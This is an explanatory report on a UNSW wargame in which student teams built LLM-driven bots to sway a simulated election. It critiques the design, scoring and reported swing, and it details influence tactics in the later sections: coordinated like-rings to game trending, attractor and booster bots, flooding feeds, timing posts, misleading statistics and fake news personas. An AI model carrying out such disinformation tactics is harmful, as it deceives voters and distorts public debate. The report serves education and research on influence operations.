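# The UNSW social media wargame on AI bots and elections

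## What the wargame was and what its organisers reported

In September and October 2025, UNSW Sydney ran Capture the Narrative, a four-week competition in which student teams built AI-driven bots to sway a simulated election on a simulated social network. The candidates, Victor Hawthorne on the left and Marina Castillo on the right, were competing to lead Kingston, a fictional South Pacific country. Hawthorne won, but when the organisers reran the election without the bots' posts, Castillo won. In January 2026 the organisers reported a swing of 1.78 percentage points in vote share between the two runs and concluded that the students' bots had changed the result.

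Hawthorne took 51.28% of the vote with the bots present, according to UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event*. Castillo took 50.5% without them. "The bots swung the election," said Hammond Pearce, who led the competition. In The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, Pearce and his colleagues Alexandra Vassar and Rahat Masood described the game as "rare, measurable evidence" that small teams with consumer-grade AI can flood a platform and even swing an election. The full text also appears as Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026).

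That sentence combines a claim about Kingston with a claim about real elections. Kingston is simulated in software, so rerunning the software is a sensible way to test whether the bots changed the winner there. But rerunning it can't settle whether similar bots could change the winner of a real election, because that depends on how closely Kingston's voters resemble real ones. Pearce has sometimes moved from one claim to the other rather quickly. In UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025), he said the campaigns had measurably affected the simulated world "just as real-world bot campaigns impact the real-world too".

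Teams campaigned for both candidates, so the reported swing is the net effect of opposing efforts that partly cancelled out. It doesn't measure what one coordinated campaign could do unopposed.

### Bots, influence operations and wargames

A social media bot is an account run by software instead of a person. Most have nothing to do with politics. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) sorts Twitter's bots into spambots, paybots (which might copy a respected outlet's posts and swap in links that earn their creator money) and influence bots, which try to shape the conversation on a topic. The students in Capture the Narrative built influence bots.

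Nobody has a firm count of bots on real platforms. Subrahmanian and colleagues cite a Twitter filing that put them at about 8.5% of users, while *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025) recounts that Elon Musk said in 2022 the figure was at least 20%. Much bot research focuses on detection. A program extracts features from an account's profile and posts, and a trained model estimates how likely the account is to be automated. UNSW's organisers didn't need to detect bots because they had issued the teams' accounts themselves, so they knew which posts to remove for the rerun.

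A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write posts, hold conversations and play a character. Early social bots mostly used stock phrases, whereas a bot that uses an LLM can read a post and write a relevant reply. In the UNSW game, the teams used LLMs to write propaganda, and the organisers used them to run about 4,000 simulated citizens, who read and wrote posts on the platform and voted. The teams' bots could post and react but could not vote.

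An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to change what a public believes or talks about. Introducing an interview with two Clemson University researchers in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russia's operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to influence what people discuss. The Clemson team had tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. An operation that changes what people discuss could succeed without changing any votes. The main result from Kingston is a vote share, so it measures only one of the effects that influence operations aim for.

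A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions inside an invented scenario, usually against opponents, to learn about something that would be expensive or dangerous to try for real. In a conventional wargame described by the Australian Department of Defence (2026), more than 200 people gathered in South Australia to work through a scenario set in 2035 and explore how emerging technologies might shape military operations. In Capture the Narrative, the human players were all attackers, and software simulated the public, the politicians and the journalists. Software can be reset in a way that people can't, so the organisers could hold the election twice.

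### From capture the flag to Capture the Narrative

The name adapts "capture the flag" (CTF), a type of contest that *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) describes as a staple of cyber security education. Players break into computer systems with deliberate weaknesses and earn points for retrieving hidden "flags". The weakness might be a badly configured server, or a web form that lets an attacker send commands to the database behind it. The contest is meant to make players better defenders by teaching them how attackers think. Pearce told UNSW he wanted something "a bit like a CTF, but for AI, misinformation and social media".

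Points, a safe place to attack and students on the offensive all carried over easily from the capture-the-flag format. Scoring was harder to adapt because a team can't hand in a changed mind as it would a flag, so the organisers had to decide what would count as influence and write a scoring rule for it. The teams also shared one platform and one electorate, so each team's posts in Kingston competed for attention with every other team's. In many capture-the-flag contests, a team can solve a puzzle without affecting the others.

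In the first edition, students built bots but had no defensive phase in which to detect them, though the organisers told UNSW that they hoped to explore detection in later editions. A survey afterwards found that the players had not become more confident at spotting bots.

When the organisers announced the game in UNSW's *Groundbreaking competition shines spotlight on social media manipulation*, Masood said the purpose was to use LLMs to "demonstrate how impactful they are" in spreading misinformation. "We want people to see how easy it is to do this," said Pearce. The organisers also built the social network, the news sites and the citizens from scratch so that they could tune every part. They then found the danger they had set out to demonstrate. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it should meet the standards of an experiment before being treated as one.

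### Organisers, partners and dates

Pearce, Masood and Vassar are senior lecturers in UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering, which ran the competition with the UNSW Institute for Cyber Security. Masood was co-lead. Two outside partners, the communications firm M&C Saatchi World Services and the education programme Day of AI Australia, contributed prize money and development support.

UNSW announced the competition in August 2025, with prizes of A$5,000, A$2,500 and A$1,500 for the top three teams. Play ran from 19 September to 17 October. The four highest-scoring teams then went to Sydney for a final on 31 October, where they presented to judges from Microsoft, M&C Saatchi and Day of AI Australia and answered their questions. The winning team, CtN_QUT, was made up of four master's students from Queensland University of Technology. They had been fourth at the end of the four weeks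 of play, but their work on undecided voters persuaded the judges.

First prize went to the team that argued its case best in person, so it is poor evidence of which team moved the most votes. CtN_QUT were also the only finalists who had backed Hawthorne, UNSW reported. Three of the four highest-scoring teams had worked for Castillo, who did worse with the bots than without them. One possible explanation is that the many lower-placed teams may have leaned towards Hawthorne, but on its face, a high score did not guarantee that a team had helped its candidate.

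The result of the rerun was public by November 2025. In UNSW's account of the competition from that month, Pearce described a shift of 1.7%, and on 27 November Mackey-Laws wrote of "almost two percentage points". The organisers' article in The Conversation on 16 January 2026 gave the more exact figure of 1.78 and brought the story to a wider public. It appeared a month after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and opened with the AI-generated falsehoods that had followed the attack, including a faked photograph of make-up artists applying fake blood to a survivor. The organisers recommended better digital literacy.

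Southern Cross University's *Capture the Narrative* (2026) advertised a seminar on 7 April 2026 at which Pearce would present the outcomes. The security news site Dark Reading reported on the game the same month. The organisers published their research paper, which covers the game's design and the survey of players, in July.

### How many people played

Published figures for the size of the competition range from 42 teams to 108. They mostly count different things.

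| Figure | What it counts | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 277 students, 18 universities | People who signed up | The reach of the recruitment |
| 108 teams | Teams that registered | The size of the field at the start |
| "More than 75 teams" | Teams that "took part", with no definition | Little, unless UNSW explains it |
| 42 teams | Teams that scored at least one point | The number that demonstrably competed |

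The organisers wrote in The Conversation that they had "challenged 108 teams". They invited that many, but only 42 (39%) ever scored, so readers could easily overestimate how many teams fought over Kingston for the month. UNSW's November publicity gave a figure of 75, which may count the teams that met some intermediate test, such as having posted at all, but that is a guess.

The teams' bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. That averages about 65,000 posts per team across all 108 teams, or about 168,000 if the 42 scoring teams wrote nearly all of them. A similar event would need enough computing power for teams posting at the higher rate, and its organisers could expect a large share of registered teams to drop out.

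The safer number for the claim that small groups of students changed the outcome is 42. It also makes the claim slightly more impressive, because it means fewer people did the work.

### The "world first" claim

Glasswings' *World-first social media wargame reveals how AI bots can swing elections* (2026) reposts the January article under its original headline, which contains the broadest claim. In the article itself, the organisers were more careful, claiming a world first only for a wargame in which students build AI bots, with a fictional election as the target. There had been several earlier events, and each of these qualifications (students, AI bots, a fictional election) excludes at least one of them.

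Simulated social networks for training people against propaganda already existed. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) launched one, Somulator, in 2022, mainly for staff in the armed forces, the emergency services and government, according to Byrknes and Bergh's *Creating content for social media training in Somulator* (2024). It has online newspapers and imitations of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram (FFI, *Somulator*). An FFI fact sheet describes its use in a NATO exercise and in a Norwegian one where up to 3,000 participants could sign in. These exercises could reasonably be called social media wargames too, since trainers control the hostile accounts, posting material they have prepared or write on the spot, and trainees have to deal with it.

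In February 2011 a group called the Web Ecology Project held an earlier contest between bot-builders, Socialbots, in which three teams wrote bots to win the attention of 500 Twitter users. The project's director, Tim Hwang, told the US radio programme On the Media that it was "sort of like social battlebots". Two members of the winning team describe the contest in *Socialbots*, by Hwang, Ian Pearce (not UNSW's Hammond Pearce) and Nanis. A team earned one point for each target who followed its lead bot and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned the bot, and lost 15 points if Twitter shut the bot down. The teams had two weeks to program their bots, which then ran for two weeks without human help, apart from one day in the middle when teams could change their code.

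The winning bot, "James M. Titus", posted cat photographs, followed all 500 targets and later pestered them with random questions. When someone answered, it replied after a couple of hours with a stock phrase such as "right on baby!" It finished with 701 points, against 183 and 170 for the other teams. Mentions accounted for 594 of its points, and the last-placed team gained more followers than James did, 119 to 107. The losing teams had tried to make their bots more realistic and less pushy. One of them also set up an account to warn the targets that James looked like a bot, but the warnings gained James more points than they lost it, because people wrote to James to ask whether it was true.

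Linux Journal's *Hacking with Humor* quotes a description of Socialbots as "the first-ever competitive event" in large-scale robotic influence of online groups. The following year the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a Californian forecasting organisation, co-hosted a contest where people designed bots through a web form. IFTF's *Social Bot Competition 2012* (2012) calls that contest "first of its kind".

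A more similar exercise took place on Twitter in the autumn of 2014, when teams ran influence bots in the argument over vaccination. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the records for its Twitter Bot Challenge. For four weeks in early 2015, six teams searched a replay of 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets for bots promoting pro-vaccination views. There were 39, though the teams didn't know the number. As Subrahmanian and colleagues explain, a correct guess earned a point, a wrong one lost a quarter of a point, and a team that found every bot gained another point for each day remaining. DARPA rewarded speed because finding a bot after it has done its damage is of little use. The firm Sentimetrix won by finding all 39 bots by day 16, with one wrong guess. The University of Southern California made no wrong guesses but took six days longer and came second.

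DARPA's players were therefore defenders, while UNSW's were attackers. DARPA's teams also worked with a recording of account activity, which they could not influence, whereas Kingston's citizens read the bots' posts and could reply, change their minds and vote differently.

This comparison contradicts the broad headline but not the organisers' narrower wording. None of the earlier events combined LLM-written campaigns with an electorate that responded to them and then voted. Their organisers also couldn't have rerun the same weeks with the same population but without the bots, which is how UNSW was able to report a swing. To do this, UNSW gave up a human audience, whereas James M. Titus had 107 real followers, and real people wrote to ask whether he was a bot.

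## Building the simulated country and its voters

Kingston consists of a social network, a small news industry that reports on it, and the simulated citizens. Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026) describe these parts in *On Capturing the Narrative* in enough detail for another university to attempt its own version, but they don't publish the rule for changing a citizen's opinions. That rule probably affects the size of any swing more than the rest of the design does.

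### Legit Social

Legit Social, the game's social network, is modelled on early Twitter and Bluesky. Users write short posts (Pearce called them "twoots"), share images and news links, and like, repost or reply to other posts. They can also follow one another, search, and use hashtags. Each account has a profile and posting history, and the teams' bots looked like ordinary users to the simulated citizens.

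A trending algorithm puts popular posts and hashtags on a homepage for the whole platform, where they can reach citizens who don't follow the accounts that posted them. The organisers haven't published the algorithm, but one team found that 39 quick likes were enough to get a post to the top. Pearce told Mackey-Laws that whenever one of the team's 40 bots posted, the other 39 liked the post within minutes. Thirty-nine is about 1% of the number of voters in Kingston. The algorithm apparently did little to discount likes that arrived together from the same small group, and adding such a discount would make it harder for bots to promote their posts.

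Teams controlled their accounts through a public application programming interface (API), which lets a program do what a person would do on screen. The organisers also supplied a Python code template that already connected to the platform, so students didn't have to start from scratch. Because the organisers issued the accounts, teams didn't have to create fake ones that could pass a real company's checks. The game therefore tested whether teams could get attention and change opinions, but not whether they could avoid being banned.

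Building a social network from scratch takes a lot of work, but organisers can adapt existing software instead. Havel describes in Canadian Army Today how the designers of another wargame adapted Discord, a chat service developed for gaming communities. They programmed bots to simulate trending topics from the audience's activity and to give audience members their own feeds of targeted content. They used Discord's permissions to control who could see each channel, and the same server had rooms where the teams and facilitators could meet and plan. The designers had it working "in a short amount of time". An organiser could also install Mastodon, a free social network that anyone can run on a private server, or start from the public code of *ElecTwit* (2026), a framework for studying persuasion among characters run by LLMs.

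Owning the whole platform takes extra work, but it lets an organiser rewrite the trending algorithm and record which posts each citizen reads. But few people have used Legit Social, so its faults are less likely to be found than those of a widely used program. A fault could favour one candidate for a month without anyone noticing.

### The news sites and the seven special characters

Kingston has two news sites, the Daily Kingston and the Kingston Herald, and each candidate has a campaign website. The organisers made the news sites with Jekyll, a free tool that turns text files into web pages, so this part of a wargame can be fairly cheap.

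Seven special characters have more abilities and visibility than ordinary citizens: two journalists, two opinion columnists, the two candidates and the outgoing president. LLMs write for all of them. The journalists search Legit Social and write stories based partly on what they find there, and the columnists turn the same material into opinion pieces. The organisers also ran weekly polls and staged debates, which gave the citizens something to react to besides each other and the bots.

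A bot's post can also reach voters through the journalists and columnists. A false claim can start on Legit Social and reappear as a news story under a newspaper's name. Teams earned extra points when one of these characters quoted them.

How well that works depends on how credulous the journalists are, and the organisers don't say what they told them to do. Kingston has only two reporters, while a real country has many newsrooms, some of which would check a rumour before printing it. If the organisers told both reporters to cover whatever was trending, 39 quick likes could be enough to get national news coverage, but if they told both to ask for evidence, the same post might have gone no further than the homepage.

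### One simulated citizen

Each citizen started as a profile with 40 parts. Vassar and colleagues list age, gender, family and employment status, economic position, opinions on controversial and uncontroversial issues, and an initial political alignment. UNSW also mentions pet ownership. The organisers then used AI to generate the citizens' opinions and behaviours from fictional backstories.

A builder could replace the 40 fields with a free-form profile, such as a page of biography, and have the LLM generate the citizen's opinions from that. This allows for odder and more particular people, but it makes their opinions hard to measure. To find out whether a citizen had moved towards Castillo, the organisers would have to keep putting questions to the LLM, and the answers might depend on the wording. When each opinion has its own field, a program can record every change as it happens, but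 citizens can only change in ways that the builder thought of in advance. If a team invented a scandal on a subject with no field, the candidate might still lose votes, but the program wouldn't record a change of opinion on any issue. Kingston's citizens have both fields and backstories, which gives them some individual character while keeping their opinions measurable, although a backstory could contradict the fields.

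The profiles also determine how close the election is before the campaign begins, and the organisers chose a tight race. In a country that favoured one candidate by 60 to 40, a swing of 1.78 points would not have changed the winner.

A finite-state machine then decides what the citizen does. This is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows rules for moving between them, as a traffic light does. Here the states are activities, such as browsing the feed, reacting to a post, writing one or reading the news. The organisers could have asked an LLM what each citizen would like to do next, but that would have meant many more requests to the model and a less predictable workload. The drawback of a state machine is that citizens only do what is on the list. For example, they won't log off for a week when their feed is full of spam, as real users might, unless the builder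 has included a state for it.

After each interaction, a probabilistic update function determines whether and how the citizen's views change. Because chance plays a part, two identical citizens could read the same post and only one of them might change their views. The function might alter an opinion on an issue, a political belief or the citizen's preferred candidate.

Citizens of Kingston can change their views only in response to content and events inside the simulation. They don't argue with relatives or see for themselves that the local hospital is doing fine. Social media is one influence among many for most real voters, but in Kingston it supplies much of what could change a vote, either directly or through the news. This probably makes the citizens easier to sway than real voters, even if they resemble them in every other way.

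In the last step, each citizen voted on election night, according to the organisers' article on Open Forum. With full turnout, a campaign could win only by changing which candidate people preferred. Real operations sometimes try to persuade the other side's supporters to stay at home, and a game in which everyone votes can't measure that.

### How one post could change a vote

The post, the citizen and the outcome in the example below are made up, but the steps use the parts that the organisers describe.

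Suppose a bot working for Hawthorne posts that Castillo plans to close Kingston's only maternity ward. The team's other bots like and repost it, and the trending algorithm moves it to the homepage. Ana, a simulated shop assistant with two children and a slight preference for Castillo, is in the browsing state and sees the post. The update function runs and, by chance, changes nothing.

Meanwhile, one of the journalists searches Legit Social, finds the hashtag and writes a story for the Kingston Herald about public anger over the ward. The next day the state machine moves Ana to reading the news, and she finds the story. The update function runs again, and this time it changes her recorded opinion on health policy and switches her preferred candidate to Hawthorne. She then writes a post about the ward, and her followers see the claim coming from an ordinary citizen. If nothing she reads before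 election night switches her back, she votes for Hawthorne.

Ana has now read the claim twice, in what looked like two separate places, and both times it came from the same team.

### How the update function determines the bots' power

With a different update function, Ana might have read both items and stayed with Castillo. A very simple model shows how much this could matter. Assume that whenever citizens read a post favouring the candidate they don't support, they switch sides with probability *p*, and that nothing else affects them. Let *h* be the share of the posts they read that favour Hawthorne, and let *x₀* be Hawthorne's support at the start. After each citizen has read *n* posts, Hawthorne's expected support is:

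*x* = *h* + (*x₀* − *h*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Now suppose that the race starts level, that 60% of posts favour Hawthorne and that each citizen reads 100 of them.

| Chance of switching after each opposing post | Hawthorne's expected vote | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.1% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 56.3% | 6.3 |

Every row has the same bots, posts and readers. The rows differ only in one number, which the builder chose before the first bot posted. Changing that number turns an almost useless campaign into a comfortable win.

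Kingston's function is surely more complicated than this, and may take account of a citizen's profile or what a post says. But the organisers still had to choose its probabilities, and they don't say how they did so or whether they compared them with evidence about how often real people change their minds.

The form of the rule also affects which strategies work. In the simple model, if citizens keep reading for long enough, Hawthorne's share of the vote approaches his share of the posts, wherever it started. A careful argument has no more effect than a crude slogan, so the best strategy is to post as much as possible. Flooding the platform would work less well if a builder made the tenth post on a subject count for less than the first, or made committed supporters harder to persuade.

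Some teams favoured volume over quality, and Mackey-Laws writes that they showed "quantity can rival quality when it comes to influence". That may be true of persuasion in general, or it may be a direct result of how the organisers wrote the update function. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the function.

### Thousands of citizens sharing a few models

LLMs write the text for all of these characters. The organisers used a pool of LLM instances, which are running copies of a model, with different configurations for citizens, journalists, columnists, candidates and the outgoing president. Running a separate instance for each of the 4,000 citizens would be wasteful, since most would be idle at any moment. In systems of this kind, each request usually includes the character's profile and some recent history, so the same instance can write as a pensioner and then as a student.

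The published totals allow a rough estimate of the pool's load. Bots wrote about 60% of the platform's posts, so other accounts wrote about 4.7 million. If citizens wrote nearly all of these, they averaged almost 1,200 posts each, or 42 a day. The pool would have had to write about two posts a second, day and night, for four weeks, in addition to any work it did when citizens were only reading. An organiser with a smaller budget could simulate fewer citizens or have each one post less. Posting less might also be more realistic, since most people don't post 42 times a day.

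Sharing models saves money, but it also means that citizens with very different profiles can share the same habits. A tendency to distrust unsourced claims, for example, may appear in thousands of characters run by the same model, whatever their age or politics. *ElecTwit* reports a case in which LLM agents became obsessed with "ink" and collectively demanded written proof. It also found that models differed in how much they tried to persuade and in the techniques they used, so changing the model may also change how the simulated electorate behaves.

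The winning team in Sydney may have seen this kind of model behaviour. According to UNSW, the team told the judges that Kingston's undecided voters "wanted credible data and evidence before deciding which candidate to trust". The organisers' profiles may have made those citizens cautious, or the model may write that way whenever it plays an undecided voter. In the second case, the team would have learned something about the model but little about undecided voters. Running the same citizens on a second model would help distinguish these explanations.

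Outsiders can't try this because the organisers haven't named their models. They could be more open. Day of AI Australia, one of the competition's partners, has a different game for schools called Win the Farm, which uses Google's Gemma models, according to Google Cloud's *Day of AI Australia*. A small team built it in under four months. It can support more than 350 student teams at once on rented computing power that expands with demand, and it has generated over 120,000 posts, about 1% of the total in Kingston. The page is advertising, so it is a poor guide to how well the game works. But naming the model is useful because anyone can download Gemma and keep a copy, so an organiser could rerun an election years later with the same model playing the voters. If a model is available only through a company's own servers, the company can change or withdraw it at any time.

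### What the organisers have not published

Another team could build something like Kingston from the paper, but it couldn't reproduce the election.

| Part | What the paper gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legit Social | Popular posts and hashtags reach a shared homepage | The trending formula, and how a citizen's feed selects posts |
| Profiles | 40 parts, with examples | The full list, and the mix of values across the population |
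| State machine | Examples of the activities | The rules for moving between them, and how often citizens are active |
| Update function | When it runs and what it can change | The function itself and its probabilities |
| LLMs | A shared pool, configured by role | The models' names, settings and instructions |
| Vote | Who can vote | Whether a vote simply follows the recorded preference or comes from a new request to an LLM |

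The paper also doesn't explain which tasks the LLMs perform and which the update function performs. An LLM might read each post and judge how convincing it is, and the function might then turn that judgement into a probability. Alternatively, the function might use only a post's topic and the candidate it favours, and the LLM might write a suitable reply afterwards. In the second design, a citizen could write that a bot's evidence had persuaded them even though the evidence hadn't affected the change.

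Some of this secrecy made sense during the competition, because a team that knew the update function could have designed its posts around it. It may still make sense if the organisers plan to reuse the function, and UNSW said in November 2025 that the game would return in 2026 with a new story. But IO Factory, another simulator, has a published update formula. Even without publishing their function, the organisers could rerun the election with the probabilities halved and then doubled, and report the swing each time.

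## Scoring the teams, and the tactics that scoring rewarded

During the four weeks of play, students could follow their candidate's standing in weekly polls and their team's on a public leaderboard. Many teams seem to have built their campaigns around the leaderboard. Vassar and colleagues concluded that their engagement points had rewarded volume over nuance, and that teams had adapted by spamming. This affects how to interpret the swing, because the bots that changed Kingston's result were built to score points.

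### What each team could do

The organisers assigned teams alternately to Hawthorne and Castillo as they enrolled, so each candidate started with about 54 of the 108 registered teams. Students didn't choose their candidate, which stopped the more popular one from attracting most of the strong programmers. But only 42 teams scored, and the organisers haven't published how many of those worked for each candidate. If 25 had worked for Hawthorne and 17 for Castillo, Hawthorne would have had almost 50% more active teams, which alone might explain why the bots' net effect favoured him. Assigning teams only once they had a working bot could reduce this risk, but organisers should report the final split either way.

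Each team could have up to 41 accounts, with one main account run by a human and 40 bots. If all 42 scoring teams used their full allowance, they had a total of 1,722 accounts in a country of 4,000 voters. The published rules limit the number of accounts but mention no limit on posts.

Posts were also cheap. Teams spent between nothing and A$100, according to daily.dev's summary of Dark Reading's article. A team that spent A$100 and wrote 168,000 posts, the average for a scoring team, would have paid about 0.06 cents per post.

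The organisers told teams to take control of the narrative on Legit Social, by promoting stories that helped their candidate and suppressing ones that didn't, and to get the highest score they could. Whether a team could do both at once depended on how closely the score followed the votes.

### The story score

The story score was the game's main measure. Software tracked each citizen's preferred candidate and their opinions on certain political issues. When one of these changed, credit went to every team whose posts the citizen had read since their previous update. Changes closer to election day earned more, because the organisers wanted to reflect the growing importance of late messages in a campaign. They haven't published the weights.

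Teams could also earn story points from events in the game. After each weekly poll, the organisers gave a bonus to the teams working for the leading candidate. The race was so close that a lead could easily fall within the poll's margin of error, in which case all the teams on one side would have gained from luck. A quotation from one of Kingston's journalists or columnists also earned extra points.

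An invented example shows how the basic credit worked. Tomas, a simulated retired fisherman, prefers Hawthorne. Since his last update he has read eleven posts by player bots:

- nine near-identical slogans for Castillo, all from Team A
- one post from Team B explaining what Castillo's policy on fishing quotas would mean for a boat like his
- one post for Hawthorne from Team C

Tomas then switches to Castillo. Teams A and B both get credit, although Team B's post alone may have persuaded him. Going by the organisers' description of the rule, the teams don't split the credit, and Team A earns no more for its nine posts than Team B does for its one.

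It is less clear whether Team C earned points. Vassar and colleagues write that credit went to "all teams" whose posts the citizen had read, but they don't specify whether that included teams working for the other candidate. Read literally, the rule gives Team C points for losing a voter. The organisers may well have excluded opposing teams, since that would be the obvious thing to do, but the published description doesn't confirm it.

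The description also doesn't specify how many posts a citizen usually read between updates. Elsewhere in the paper, the update function runs after each interaction. If an interaction was a single post, only one team would normally have been eligible for credit. If it was a whole browsing session, dozens of teams might have been eligible, though most would have done nothing to earn the credit.

Under this rule a team could do well while its candidate did badly. A team earned points when a citizen changed their opinion on fishing quotas, even if their vote stayed the same. This may partly explain why three of the four highest-scoring teams had worked for Castillo, who lost. She may also have led most of the weekly polls, earning her teams the bonuses, but the organisers haven't published the poll results.

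### Why reach paid better than persuasion

To get credit for a citizen's change of mind, a team needed a post of any quality among those the citizen had recently read. Taken literally, the rule would have rewarded a team for a post unrelated to the election if a citizen happened to change their mind after seeing it.

A simple model gives an idea of how strongly this favoured volume. In any period between updates, let *r* be the share of citizens who read at least one of a team's posts. Let *b* be the chance that something else they read changes their mind, and *e* the extra chance that the team's own posts do. With 4,000 citizens, the team's expected credits are:

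credits = 4,000 × *r* × (*b* + *e*)

Suppose that each citizen reads 20 posts between updates, picked at random from the whole platform. An average scoring team wrote about 1.4% of all posts, so 25% of citizens would see at least one of its posts. If the team doubled its output, 44% would. Suppose also that other content changes the minds of 5% of citizens in each period, half towards each candidate, and that an average team's posts change the minds of another 1% of its readers towards its own candidate.

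| Team | Credits if teams on both sides are rewarded | Credits if only the side that gains is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 35 |
| Twice as persuasive | 70 | 45 |
| Twice as many posts | 104 | 61 |
| Twice as many posts, which persuade nobody | 87 | 44 |

Doubling output scores higher than doubling persuasiveness, however the organisers treated opposing teams. Even the team that persuades nobody outscores the average team in both columns. These inputs are guesses, but the order of the middle two rows is hard to reverse. For doubling persuasiveness to score higher, one team's posts would have to change nearly three times as many of its readers' minds as everything else those readers saw, which is very unlikely with dozens of teams on the platform.

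Doubling a team's output by running a program more often is also easier than making its posts twice as persuasive, which is a research problem.

Vassar and colleagues blame the engagement score for the spam. Judging by the model, the story score seems to have encouraged it too, so an organiser who removed only the engagement score would probably still get a lot of spam.

### The engagement score

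Teams earned engagement points when their posts received likes and reposts, with extra weight for posts that reached the platform's homepage. They could score without changing any citizen's mind. The organisers wanted the scoring to reproduce the incentives of real platforms, which reward visibility whether or not it has any deeper effect.

The paper doesn't specify whether likes from a team's own bots counted. If they did, a team whose 40 bots each posted once and liked one another's posts would collect 1,560 likes without any from citizens. Even if they didn't, these likes could push a post onto the homepage, where citizens would see it and might like it. The post would then be part of those citizens' recent reading, which could earn the team story points as well.

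It isn't clear how the two scores combined into a final ranking. The paper calls the story score primary, but UNSW's report on the final mentions only points "for engagement within the platform" and says those points decided which four teams went to Sydney. UNSW's August announcement also put engagement first, followed by success in amplifying and suppressing target messages, and described players as chasing likes and followers. A student who had read it could reasonably have expected likes to matter most.

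### Seven million posts

The bots wrote seven million posts, an average of roughly 168,000 per scoring team, or 6,000 per team per day. At that rate, a team using all 40 bots would have made 150 posts per bot per day, about one every ten minutes around the clock, compared with about 42 a day for a simulated citizen. The organisers haven't published counts for individual teams, so a handful of very busy teams could have written most of the posts.

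The platform gained about 420,000 posts a day, including the citizens' own. Nobody outside the project knows how many of these the citizens read. If each citizen had read 100 a day, posts would have been read 400,000 times in total, slightly less than once per post. The typical post would then have had one citizen reader or none, while a post on the homepage could have had thousands. This helps explain why teams, as Mackey-Laws found, cared more about getting content to trend quickly than about writing perfect posts.

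Many of the accounts that reacted to a bot's post must have been other bots. The organisers wrote on Open Forum that their platform had become a "closed loop" in which bots talked to bots to provoke emotional reactions from humans, although the audience in Kingston was also simulated.

### What students planned and what they did

The organisers asked students about strategy before and after the game. Beforehand, about a quarter of respondents (59) said they had a plan, and 42 of them described it. Afterwards, 44 described what they had done. The organisers sorted the descriptions into themes. Some fitted more than one, so the counts add up to more than the number of respondents.

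The largest group of plans, with 17, was the vaguest, and included those of students who mainly wanted to learn or who hoped to win but hadn't worked out how. Fourteen plans involved technical methods of exploiting the platform's reward system. Eleven aimed to maximise visibility through constant activity and many hashtags, and nine aimed to build credible personas. Five involved psychological manipulation, such as creating an illusion of consensus, and five involved stirring up conflict with extremist characters.

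In the later survey, nine respondents described automated systems for producing and delivering content. Eight had given their bots specialised roles, eight had copied trending material, and eight had divided the work among team members, for example between psychology and programming. Seven had focused on the simulated citizens, either appealing to them individually or filling their notifications. Only four described personas or fake narratives.

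Seven respondents explicitly described switching to spam. They had intended "cohesive and subtle influence" but gave it up when they realised that the platform rewarded volume more than quality.

Vassar and colleagues state in their abstract that "most teams" put high-volume posting ahead of nuanced influence. The survey doesn't establish this, because seven out of 44 is only 16%. Its respondents were also individual students, so several could have belonged to the same team, and students who gave up early probably had less reason to answer. The organisers may be relying on the platform's records, which would be much better evidence. A table of posts per team would show whether the claim is correct.

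The pivot also doesn't fully explain the volume. Some students turned to spam because of the scoring system, but eleven had guessed how a contest like this would work and planned for constant activity before they saw the leaderboard.

Another cause the organisers mention is that nothing was at stake. Nobody in Kingston could be hurt, which may have made students more willing to spam. On a real platform, a team posting every ten minutes from 40 accounts would also risk losing those accounts. This gives real operators a reason for restraint that the players lacked, though real campaigns use several of the same tactics.

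### The tactics

The team that put its posts on the homepage with 39 quick likes relied only on the volume of likes. Other teams were more organised, and some used "attractor" bots, whose posts were meant to draw attention, and "booster" bots that promoted those posts. According to Mackey-Laws, some teams also set up shared servers to amplify one another's content. The scoring rules encouraged allies to cooperate, because a poll lead earned a bonus for every team on that side, and two teams that reached the same citizen could both get credit.

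Masood told Mackey-Laws that "timing was everything". Some groups gained disproportionate influence over the citizens by posting while other teams were offline, presumably because not every team ran its bots all night. In the model above, if every rival bot stopped and the citizens kept posting as usual, an average team's chance of appearing among a citizen's 20 posts would double from 25% to 50%, without the team posting more. The scoring also gave extra weight to late changes of opinion, so teams had a separate reason to save effort for the last week.

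Some teams achieved something similar by flooding citizens with so many targeted messages that they drowned out their competitors. The other teams then had to post more to keep the same share of attention, which may partly explain the total of seven million posts.

Negative messages drew more engagement than praise. Teams found it easier to provoke reactions against a candidate than to build support for one, and a finalist told the organisers, "We needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement." But a harsh post can collect hundreds of likes from accounts that already agree with it, some of them bots, without changing any votes. The organisers have a record of what each citizen read and when their preferences changed, so they could compare engagement with votes directly, but they haven't published a comparison.

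Most teams nevertheless avoided hate speech and openly offensive content. They wrote posts that sounded reasonable, often with misleading statistics, or posed as news outlets. Pearce said the dangerous material was "the stuff with a veneer of respectability". This does not contradict the finalist's remark about toxicity, because a false figure about an opponent's record can be hostile and still look respectable.

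Some students had planned to build up a trustworthy news account or a moderate persona before gradually introducing political content. The drop from nine planned personas to four reported ones suggests that teams tended to abandon this approach during the competition, although the organisers used different themes in the two surveys, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Four weeks gave teams little time to earn a reputation, whereas a spam bot could start collecting points on the first day.

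A few teams tried to work out which accounts belonged to citizens, since only citizens, not other teams' bots, could vote. UNSW reported that some teams identified citizens "with up to 85% accuracy" and tailored posts to them, but it didn't explain how the accuracy was measured. If the figure refers to telling citizens from bots, it should be compared with 70%, the accuracy of a program that labelled all 4,000 citizens and 1,722 team accounts as citizens. An accuracy of 85% is a useful improvement on that, but much less impressive than it first sounds.

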